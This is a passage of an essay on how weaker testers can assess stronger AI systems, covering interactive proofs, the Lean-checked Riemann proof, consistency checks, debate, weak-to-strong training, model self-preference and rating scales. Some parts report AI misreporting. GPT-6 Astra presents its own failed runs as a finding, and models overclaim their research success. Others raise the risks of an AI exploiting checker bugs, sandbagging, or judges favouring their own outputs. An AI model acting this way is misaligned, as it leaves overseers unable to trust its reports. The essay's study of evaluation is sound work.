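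Suppose the adult had claimed £15 instead. The two values of the first formula would have to add up to 15, so the adult might offer $9x + 3$ when the truth is $8x + 3$. Both formulas describe straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once, so whichever false line the adult chooses, at least 100 of the 101 numbers the child might pick will leave the adult with another false figure to defend. If she picks 57, the false formula gives 516. The adult then has to lie about $y$ as well, but the child does the last calculation herself, so the lie gets past her at most 2 times in 101. She can reduce that chance by picking from a wider range of numbers. With 30 switches, she would need 30 rounds of questions instead of a billion additions.

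In 1990 Adi Shamir used a more elaborate version of this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. *IP* is the class of questions that a fast verifier can settle by interactive proof. *PSPACE* is the class that a computer can settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes Smith's example of chess on a board of any size, with a limit on the length of the game. So in principle the child could satisfy herself that White can force a win, even if she couldn't follow the game.

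This guarantee is useful to a weak tester because it holds however clever or dishonest the prover is. But it applies only if the question has an exact mathematical form, which the essay on tax law doesn't, the prover can't predict the verifier's random choices, and the verifier calculates correctly. The prover must also be able to compute its replies, which for the hardest questions in PSPACE might be far beyond any real machine, even one that had guessed the right answer. And an interactive proof shows only that an answer is right, not how much more capable the prover is than the verifier.

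### Outcomes that mark themselves

In many tests the tester doesn't need an answer key because the result is obvious. Smith observed that this is true of chess, at least until both players are perfect, because the referee need only check that the moves are legal.

Predictions are also easy to check, but the tester has to wait for the events and then separate skill from luck. Someone who guesses blindly at ten yes-or-no questions gets eight or more right about one time in 18. The child should therefore ask about many matches, and choose ones that neither adult is playing in.

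To test programming, she can ask each adult to write a program that puts names in alphabetical order, then run it on her class register. She can quickly see whether the names are in order and whether anyone is missing. But she learns only how the program handles the lists she tries. A program that stored the right order for her class would pass, so she should use lists the programmer hasn't seen.

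A mathematical proof doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every case. It can be very long and hard to follow, but if its author writes it in a formal language, a small program can check every step.

### Seventeen million lines

The *Riemann hypothesis* is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish.

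People who work on Lean and on Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that the formal statement was correct, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that the proof was valid.

The last of these needed no mathematical insight. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted program called the kernel, which has to accept every proof. Such a checker only applies fixed rules to one step after another. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes and another, called con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Both ran on large computers, since even con-leche needs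 about 50 gigabytes of memory. But both checkers are far simpler than the AI that helped write the proof, and neither could have found it.

A small checker can still have bugs. In 2026 people used AI to find several in the Lean kernel and in other checkers, and some began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless asked to. The remedy was to use several checkers, written by different authors in different programming languages, so that a mistake in one would probably not be in the others. Breitner's checker, con-leche, also comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the AI family under test also helped with the marking. Dozens of other people compiled the code for themselves and got the same file, which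 makes this less worrying.

No checker can confirm that a theorem means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement covered only natural numbers below 0, it would be true because there are none, and an AI could prove it in one line.

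For the Riemann hypothesis, experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines that a person has to read to know what Alpöge's five theorems say, and goes through the statement clause by clause. When David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, it had no clause to exclude the point $s = 1$, where the zeta function has no value. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and if that value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real one. It took people who knew the subject, the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, to spot the problem. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the missing clause would have made no difference.

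They will sometimes have much more to read. According to the Xena post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. A recent machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the theory of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that "the Lean code checks" could easily have assumed so.

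The Riemann proof is therefore good evidence that a weak checker can certify work far beyond its own ability, as long as someone can understand the question. A ten-year-old with a big enough computer could run con-leche, but she couldn't tell whether the nineteen lines state the question correctly.

### Easy problems, tricks and failures

The child's factoring problem is easier than she thinks, because in the 1640s Pierre de Fermat described a shortcut for numbers whose two factors are fairly close together. An adult who knows the shortcut starts with the first whole number above the square root, here 8,887, squares it, subtracts 78,976,187, and checks whether the result is a perfect square. If it isn't, the adult tries 8,888, and so on. On the sixtieth try, $8{,}946^2 - 78{,}976{,}187 = 1{,}027^2$, so the factors are $8{,}946 - 1{,}027$ and $8{,}946 + 1{,}027$. This adult needs 60 tries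 where trial division needs 1,000, but may be no better than the other adult at anything else.

The child could pick primes further apart, but that would block only this trick. Mahoney's objection that nobody has proved such problems hard still applies, and events in late 2026 strengthened it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had exposed flaws in some of the internet's cryptography. The flaws are in the mathematics and were always there, so a tester who had relied on those problems being hard would have been wrong from the start. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys (about 309 digits), though 2,048-bit keys remain secure.

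A discovery of this sort would spoil a test only if it made the problems easier at the size the tester sets. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. Under this attack, making the problems bigger adds much less difficulty than cryptographers had believed. But at the sizes now in use, the attack would take vastly more computation than the older attacks, which are already far from practical.

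A tester can watch for signs that its problems are easier than they look. Weaker agents may start to pass, or the time an agent takes may hardly rise as the problems get longer. An agent may also solve some problems immediately but never solve others of the same length, which suggests that it is exploiting something about how the tester built them.

An AI that passes a test of hard problems without cheating may still do badly at other work. Smith proved that no single test of his kind can be universal. Suppose an agent does as well as possible on one test, and a second test sets its problems in a format that the first almost never uses. Add a patch to the agent that recognises the second test's problems and gives a bad answer to each. The patched agent still does as well as ever on the first test but scores zero on the second. Nobody is likely to build such an agent on purpose, but a program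 that can only factor numbers has abilities nearly as uneven. Smith also cites evidence that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A tester can't assume that this holds for an AI, so they should use several unrelated families of task.

A tester learns less from a failure than from a success. Smith made this complaint about the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. A machine that passes has shown intelligence, but an intelligent foreigner who doesn't speak the judges' language would fail. One of Smith's proofs uses a test that everyone fails. The $N$th problem is to guess the results of $N$ fresh coin tosses, so the chance of getting it right is $1/2^N$. Even over an infinite number of problems, the best possible agent can expect to get only one right. The answers are easy to check, but failing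 the test shows nothing about an agent's intelligence. An agent may also perform below its ability.

A pass sets a minimum for an agent's ability at the task, but a failure doesn't set a maximum. Planted problems alone therefore can't establish that the next version is not too far above its tester, which stepwise checking requires.

### Letting the stronger agent write the exam

*Measuring ASI*, a February 2026 blog post by 12 Grams of Carbon, proposes a test for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI far more intelligent than people. Out of concern that people would run out of questions to set for such a system, it suggests that the AI set questions for people instead. The post says the AI "is obviously an ASI" if it has the answer key, no human expert can answer the questions even with search engines and other AI models, and people can easily verify the answers once they see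 them.

It isn't obvious, because the child's factoring problem is a test of the same kind. A laptop can multiply two random 300-digit primes in a moment. No expert can factor the product, but anyone can check an answer, and the laptop already has the correct one. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* repeated the proposal later in the year, and a commenter objected that such problems are easy to construct and gave a historical example. In the 1970s, the mathematics department of Moscow State University was trying to keep out Jewish applicants and others it considered undesirable. *Jewish Problems* (Radul, 2011) explains that the department gave them special oral exam questions, designed to have simple solutions that were nearly impossible to find. The simple solutions protected the department from complaints. Its examiners didn't need to be cleverer than the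 applicants, because they already had the answers.

The proposal's defender replied that it is much harder to write a question that experts can't answer with every tool than one that a student can't answer under pressure in an oral exam. That's true, but even experts with every tool can't factor the 600-digit product.

The original post includes a fourth condition, added in response to this problem after a few prompts had been tried, that the AI must be able to solve its own test without the answer key. The post also reports a trial of the first three conditions with two leading models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini asked people to find a 20-word sentence about AI with specified first letters, a Scrabble score of 204, and character codes that add up to 14,048. This is another planted answer, and its key contains a mistake. The codes in the printed sentence add up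 to 14,016, and they reach 14,048 only if the capital M at the start is counted as lowercase. Claude listed ten words that were supposed to follow a secret rule, but when it tried to state the rule, it found that the first word broke it. It conceded that it could not reliably be its own answer key.

The fourth condition rules out the laptop, which can't factor its own product. A tester could enforce this condition by giving the questions to a fresh copy of the AI that has never seen the key, as a commenter on the post suggested. This may still fail, because two copies of one model may tend to make the same "random" choices, so the copy might guess a planted sentence that no person would think of.

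With that condition in place, though, it hardly matters who writes the questions. It is impressive when an AI solves a problem that people had failed to solve and people can check the solution. People can supply such problems themselves as long as they have unsolved ones. In the February trial, Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something it couldn't solve. Nine months later, Alpöge and a newer Claude had solved the problem, which a person had posed 167 years earlier.

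Mahoney thought a weaker tester couldn't choose hard problems, so an exam written by the stronger agent might become useful if people ran short of good questions. But an agent that chooses its own questions can choose the ones it is best at. A system with a single superhuman skill could meet all four conditions, and if two systems each wrote an exam that people failed, people couldn't tell from the results which system was more capable.

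## Judging answers the tester cannot check

Most of what people want from a capable adviser is work they can't check. The ten-year-old still can't mark the essay on tax law. A company that asks an AI for a five-year research plan can follow only one plan, so it never learns how the others would have gone. A long report may contain hundreds of claims, and each could take an afternoon to confirm. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

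A tester who can't grade an answer can still look for contradictions or have another strong agent argue against it. Researchers have also tried training a strong model on a weak judge's unreliable verdicts, and one recent proposal requires no grading.

### Two answers that cannot both be right

Suppose the child asks an adult how likely it is to rain on sports day, and the adult says 70 per cent. The next day, with no new forecast, she asks how likely it is *not* to rain, and the adult says 45 per cent. The two figures add up to 115 per cent instead of 100, so at least one is wrong. Whatever the right probability is, the errors in the two answers must add up to at least 15 percentage points, so at least one answer is off by 7.5 points or more. She can work this out without knowing anything about weather, but she can't tell which answer is wrong.

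Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this trick into a general method. The tester looks for a relation $P$ between questions that guarantees a relation $Q$ between their right answers, and then checks whether the answers of a model $f$ obey it:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

In the child's case, $P$ is "one question is the negation of the other" and $Q$ is "the two probabilities add up to 1". The tester should ask the questions in separate conversations, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

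Fluri and colleagues tried this on two OpenAI models of the time, with 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They left out questions that would resolve before 2025, so nobody could grade the forecasts. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called a violation strong if its score exceeded 0.2. The score for the child's adult would be 0.15.

| Check | What should hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
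|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The forecast 100-metre world record never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues also asked exactly the same question four times, and found that random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found by rewording. GPT-4 improved a lot on every check except Bayes' rule. They took this as a hint that complicated checks might keep exposing errors in much better models. That may be too hopeful, because Bayes' rule is scored more harshly. The score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 gives a score of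 0.2, which is already at the limit.

Their chess experiment is closer to the child's situation, because the program tested, Leela Chess Zero, plays far better than any human. A beginner knows that if a position has no pawns and no castling, turning the board round can't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Across 200,000 such positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent of cases. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put Black's chance at zero.

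Stronger play reduced these errors only slowly. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before answering, failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. An evolutionary search for positions with worse contradictions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made the suspects' criminal records better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. People who disagree about who should get bail can still agree that an extra felony shouldn't help a suspect.

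A contradiction proves that the agent has made a mistake, but finding none is only weak evidence that its answers are right. An agent that answers "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question passes the negation, paraphrase and Bayes checks but is useless as a forecaster. An agent with a consistent but false theory would pass too. So a tester can't rank two agents by counting their contradictions, since the one with fewer may just be hedging more.

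The method fails when an agent improves only on the checks its developers know about. Fluri and colleagues produced a small example of this when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent and its Bayes violations didn't fall. A tester should therefore keep some checks secret and invent new ones.

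### Setting two strong agents against each other

In *debate*, two strong agents argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it for AI in 2018. Suppose the two adults disagree about the loss on the house sale. One quotes a sentence from the tax code, and the other points out that the next sentence makes an exception. The child can read both sentences, though she couldn't have found either herself. If all goes well, the debaters reduce a question she can't judge to one she can. The interactive proofs described earlier use the same idea, but no theorem guarantees that the liar will lose a debate.

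Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth. The most encouraging test of this is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024). It used questions about short stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could see only what the debaters wrote. Khan and colleagues also ran debates with the answers swapped between the debaters, so that neither position would have an advantage. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, and language-model judges 76 per cent. Without any help, humans were right 60 per cent of the time and models 48 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, either by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing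 one, or by having a model criticise an argument and then rewriting it. This made the judges more accurate, as we would expect if it is easier to argue persuasively for the truth.

But the debaters in this experiment were "stronger" only because they had access to the story. Any of the human judges could have answered the questions after reading it, and anyone can assess a verified quotation. If an agent is cleverer than the tester, giving her the material wouldn't be enough for her to judge its answers.

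In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested that case by having weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, as well as on reading. On every kind of task, judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which one agent argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Consultancy is easy to beat, because they picked the consultant's side at random, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. The more useful comparison is with a judge who answers alone. Debate improved on that when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results on the other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier work.

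Results with people have also become less encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or the people alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple methods of this kind on people who knew that the model was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage. Arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but people who did their own research online became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was false. The paper also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work and concluded that people had probably done well there partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

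*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a series of experiments from November 2026 that bear directly on whether lies are harder to defend. Language models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. When people were unsure of the answer, the models were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. False claims did relatively worse only when the listener was already confident of the truth. Few listeners were, since they gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. Arguing for the truth also gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, which may mean that the advantage will shrink as models become more persuasive.

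These results weaken the case for debate, even though they didn't come from debates and a good opponent might have exposed some of the falsehoods. Already knowing the answer protected people from false claims, and a weaker tester doesn't have that knowledge.

The tester can check whether a debate is working by including questions she can answer by other means, without telling the debaters which ones they are. She should also make each debater argue both sides. If the same debater wins nine times out of ten whichever side he takes, the debates are measuring how persuasive he is.

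### Learning from a weaker teacher

Suppose the child marks a thousand essays as good or bad, gets a quarter of them wrong, and gives them all to an adult. The adult might copy her marks, mistakes included, or he might see what she was trying to reward and judge by that standard better than she could. If strong models do the second, a tester could train one on her own unreliable judgements and get a better judge than herself.

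Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with small models in place of people.

1. Train a small model on the right answers to a task, and measure its accuracy. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher answer new questions, mistakes and all.
3. Train a large model on the teacher's answers, and measure its accuracy. This is the student.
4. Train another copy of the large model on the right answers, to find out how well it could have done.

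They summed up the result as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{best possible} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the copy trained on right answers 80, the PGR is $12/20$, or 60 per cent. A PGR of zero means the student scored no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 100 per cent means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's score.

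The results varied widely by task. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. Adding a training term that favoured the student's own confident answers over the teacher's raised this to nearly 80 per cent. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, while students only slightly stronger than their teachers sometimes recovered more than 40 per cent. The results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where students recovered about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20, even when the gap was small. This task is the most like judging advice, which is where a weaker tester most needs the method to work.

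Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their set-up might make the method look better than it is. First, GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of writing in which people do these tasks, so the right answers may have been easy to bring out. An ability that no human has would leave no such examples. Second, a future model may be much better at predicting human mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting a small model's mistakes, so it might learn to give the answer that its teacher would wrongly approve.

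According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), a student improves on its teacher when it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making further errors elsewhere. If the child marks essays down at random when she is tired, no simple rule fits her mistakes, and the adult will ignore them. But if she always marks down long essays, he can easily learn to do the same. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and what the training rewards, and adds that a student trained for too long will start to fit the teacher's errors.

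That paper also proves a result that a tester might be able to use. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount that they disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 on some scale and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. A weaker tester cannot calculate the PGR, because that requires the right answers, but she can always measure how much the student disagrees with her. It is hard to know whether the assumptions hold, since a student that had learned the wrong lesson would disagree with its teacher too.

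To test for failure, the tester can deliberately mismark some essays whose quality she is sure of, making the same kind of mistake each time, and then check how the trained student marks similar ones. If the student repeats her mistakes, it has learned to predict her marks rather than to judge essays.

### Telling agents apart without marking them

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes comparing two agents without scoring a single answer. The idea, which came to him in a conversation with the computer scientist Santosh Vempala, is to generalise the Turing test so that any agent can be the judge. To compare agents $A$ and $B$:

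1. Tell a copy of $B$ that it will talk either to another copy of $B$ or to $A$, with equal chances.
2. If its partner is $A$, tell $A$ to pretend to be $B$.
3. After the conversation, ask the first copy of $B$ which it was talking to.
4. Repeat this many times. If $B$ is right with probability at most $\frac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is some small allowance, then $A \ge B$.

If $A \ge B$ but $B$ can't pass for $A$ in the same way, then $A$ counts as strictly more intelligent. For example, an adult who remembers being ten might pass for a ten-year-old in a typed conversation with one, but no ten-year-old could pass for a tax lawyer in a conversation with a tax lawyer. Mitropolsky reasons that an agent able to imitate $B$ perfectly can do everything $B$ can do, at least as far as $B$ can tell.

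A weaker tester can easily run the first half of this test, because nobody knows better than $B$ what $B$ is like. The test needs many conversations, though. If $B$ guesses correctly in 53 out of 100, chance could easily explain the result, since the standard error is 5 percentage points. Four hundred conversations would reduce it to 2.5.

Stepwise checking requires that if $A \ge B$ and $B \ge C$, then $A \ge C$. Mitropolsky proves this only for a special class of agents, and for a version of the test in which the judge can consult a fresh copy of itself. The agents must sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third agent, and must respond to such a request in the same way whatever came before it. In rough outline, the proof considers what happens when $B$, while testing $A$, asks it to pretend to be $C$. $A$'s imitation of $C$ must look the same to $B$ as $B$'s own, or $B$ could tell $A$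 from itself. The two imitations must also look the same to $C$, because if $C$ could see a difference, $B$ could have a copy of itself play $C$ and see it too. Since $C$ can't tell $B$'s imitation from a real $C$, it can't tell $A$'s from one either.

Mitropolsky acknowledges that this leaves out some details, including the right value of $\epsilon$, which matters in a long chain. In similar arguments in cryptography, the small advantages at each link can add up. If they do so here and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, then after 25 links the upper bound on how often the judge is right reaches 100 per cent, so it no longer limits the judge at all.

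The definition has bigger problems. It doesn't guarantee that any two agents are comparable, although Mitropolsky writes that they always are. Someone who speaks only French and someone who speaks only German can each expose the other with one question, so neither counts as at least as intelligent as the other. A developer could also give every copy of a program the same secret password. Then no other agent, however capable, could imitate the program, for a reason unrelated to intelligence. A tester should therefore read the transcripts, because if $B$ keeps winning by noticing spelling habits, the test is measuring style.

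The stronger agent is also the judge in the second half of the test. To show that $A$ is strictly better, $A$ has to try to tell itself from $B$ and succeed. If $A$ guesses at random instead, $B$ will seem to imitate it perfectly, and the test will rate the two as equal. A weaker tester would have no obvious way to notice that $A$ was guessing.

Mitropolsky reports no experiments in his post. He writes that he and his colleagues were testing leading models against one another, and acknowledges that all the models might turn out to be right only about half the time.

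### What careful marking finds

The research group Epoch AI has tried the expensive alternative of giving models real work and having its staff mark it. The staff know the work better than the models do, so they aren't weaker testers, but their marking gives some idea of what a weaker tester would miss.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first full round, in October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, and one attempt with no human help. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the items on the marking scheme. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as a failure, because the items that models meet may be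 the easy ones, and because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The mistake would have been very easy to miss because the write-up did not contradict itself, and a reader who trusted it would have come away with a false belief about AI.

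Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of automatically marked benchmarks, so a tester who relied on checkable tasks would have missed the difference. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

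The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This matters because marking by hand is slow and expensive, and the obvious way to save money is to have a strong model do it.

### A strong model as the judge

Researchers call this *self-preference*. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng define it as a model scoring its own text above other text that people consider equally good. They found that models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. Mitropolsky's test rewards a judge for recognising its own writing.

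Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more biased.

Self-preference is hard to measure, because a good model is often right to prefer its own answer, and a model that prefers its own wrong answer may just be confused about the question. To separate bias from confusion, testers can take questions the judge got wrong and measure self-preference as how much more the judge favours its own wrong answer than an equally wrong answer from another model.

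Using someone else's model as the judge avoids only the most obvious form of the bias. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and a panel of language models compared pairs of texts for how well they captured a particular style. Beliefs about who had written a text influenced the choices of both the people and the models. Hiding the author's name is an easy remedy for that bias. RAND, an American research organisation, lists other weaknesses of models as judges, including results that aren't robust and disagreement with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields and where safety is at stake.

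A tester also should not accept an agent's own account of how well it has done. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes an experiment in which leading models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The models' best efforts achieved at most 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement.

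A strong model can still save a tester a lot of work as a judge if she first checks its marks against a sample marked by competent people. The sample should include work by the judge and by closely related models, since its marks are most likely to be wrong there. This only works while people can mark the sample. Epoch's staff can do so today because they are better at the job than the models. They have already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

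Self-preference is a particular problem for stepwise checking, in which each version judges the next. A version that overrates work like its own will tend to approve successors that resemble it. If a successor improves by using methods its predecessor would never have produced, the predecessor may give it a lower score because of them.

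## Putting the scores on a scale

An AI model scores 50 per cent on a test, and its successor scores 73. On an easier test the same two models score 95 and 98, and on a harder one they score 5 and 12. The improvement is the same each time, but it looks like a gain of 23, 3 or 7 points depending on the test. Someone who used only the hardest test could truthfully report that the score had more than doubled.

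A pass rate can therefore show that the successor is better, but the tester can't tell how much better without also knowing how hard the questions were.

### Ability and difficulty on one line

*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, places test-takers and questions on the same scale. The chance that a test-taker gets a question, or *item*, right is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

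Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. With $a = 1$, the chance is 73 per cent for an ability one unit above the difficulty and 98 per cent for an ability four units above it. If the items within each of the three tests are equally hard, the two AI models are one unit apart on all three tests.

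Statisticians estimate the abilities and the difficulties together from a table of who got what right, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard a question is. This helps a weaker tester, who may not know which of her questions an expert would struggle with, because she can give them to people of mixed ability and see who fails. But statisticians who use the equation assume that everyone finds the same items hard. An adult who knows Fermat's shortcut may factor the product of two neighbouring eight-digit primes faster than the product of two six-digit primes that are far apart, while everyone else finds the longer number harder.

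The equation also shows how much precision a tester loses when its hardest items are too easy for the agent. The *information* in one answer is $a^2P(1-P)$, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With $a = 1$, an item whose difficulty matches the agent's ability carries $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. An item four units too easy carries $0.982 \times 0.018$, or about 0.018, so the tester needs roughly 14 of them to learn as much as from one matched item. A hundred matched items give a standard error of 0.2 units, while a hundred of the easy ones give 0.75, which is too rough to detect a one-unit step reliably. Items four units too hard are just as uninformative, which supports Smith's warning against setting only the hardest problems.

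The tester is worse off if the agent answers every question correctly, because the equation then fits better the higher she sets $\theta$, with no limit. However many questions she asked, she can set a minimum for the agent's ability but no maximum.

### Measuring a gap too wide for one match

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess players use. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score is

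$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives $10/11$, so the stronger player should take about 91 per cent of the points. This is the item response equation again, with an opponent in place of the item. One unit of ability is about 174 Elo points.

The child learns little about a player's strength from ten wins out of ten against a beginner. Under the formula, a strong amateur 1,000 rating points above the beginner has an expected score of 99.7 per cent, and a world champion 2,000 above has 99.999 per cent. The child would have to watch about 300 games before she could expect the amateur to drop one point.

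Chess gets around this by using players of intermediate strength. The beginner plays someone rated 400 points higher, who plays someone 400 points higher again, and so on. Four such links measure a gap of 1,600 points between two people who may never have played each other. This resembles stepwise checking, and errors accumulate in a similar way. If each link is off by 30 points at random, the total over four links will typically be off by 60, because random errors partly cancel. But if every link overstates the gap by 30 points for the same reason, the total will be 120 points too high.

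### Questions that get harder as the test-taker succeeds

An *adaptive test* chooses each question based on the previous answers, giving a harder one after a success and an easier one after a failure. The child could do this with planted problems. She starts with the product of two 2-digit primes, adds a digit whenever an adult succeeds, removes one whenever he fails, and soon settles at the length he can factor about half the time. Nearly all her questions are then close to his level, where each answer gives the most information.

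In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test like this for any agent, including animals, extraterrestrials and machines not yet built. They replace questions with small artificial worlds, where the agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The rewards take the place of instructions, since an examiner may not be able to explain a task to an ape. The test grades the worlds by a mathematical measure of complexity and picks ones that suit the agent's level. They call it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any time and still have a score, though more time makes the score more precise.

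The design suits a weaker tester because she can generate a world without being able to do well in it, and the agent's rewards in that world determine its score. She can always generate a more complex world, so the test has no obvious ceiling. But complexity isn't the same as difficulty. A world whose rewards follow coin tosses is extremely complex, but like Smith's coin-guessing test, it can't distinguish a clever agent from a foolish one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recognized part of this problem and required worlds in which better agents earn more reward.

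They also complained that nobody could compare the results of AI contests from one year to the next. Two scales now used for AI are meant to fix that.

### Joining the benchmarks together

Epoch AI's index of automatically marked benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each AI model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$. With a slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark, the expected score is

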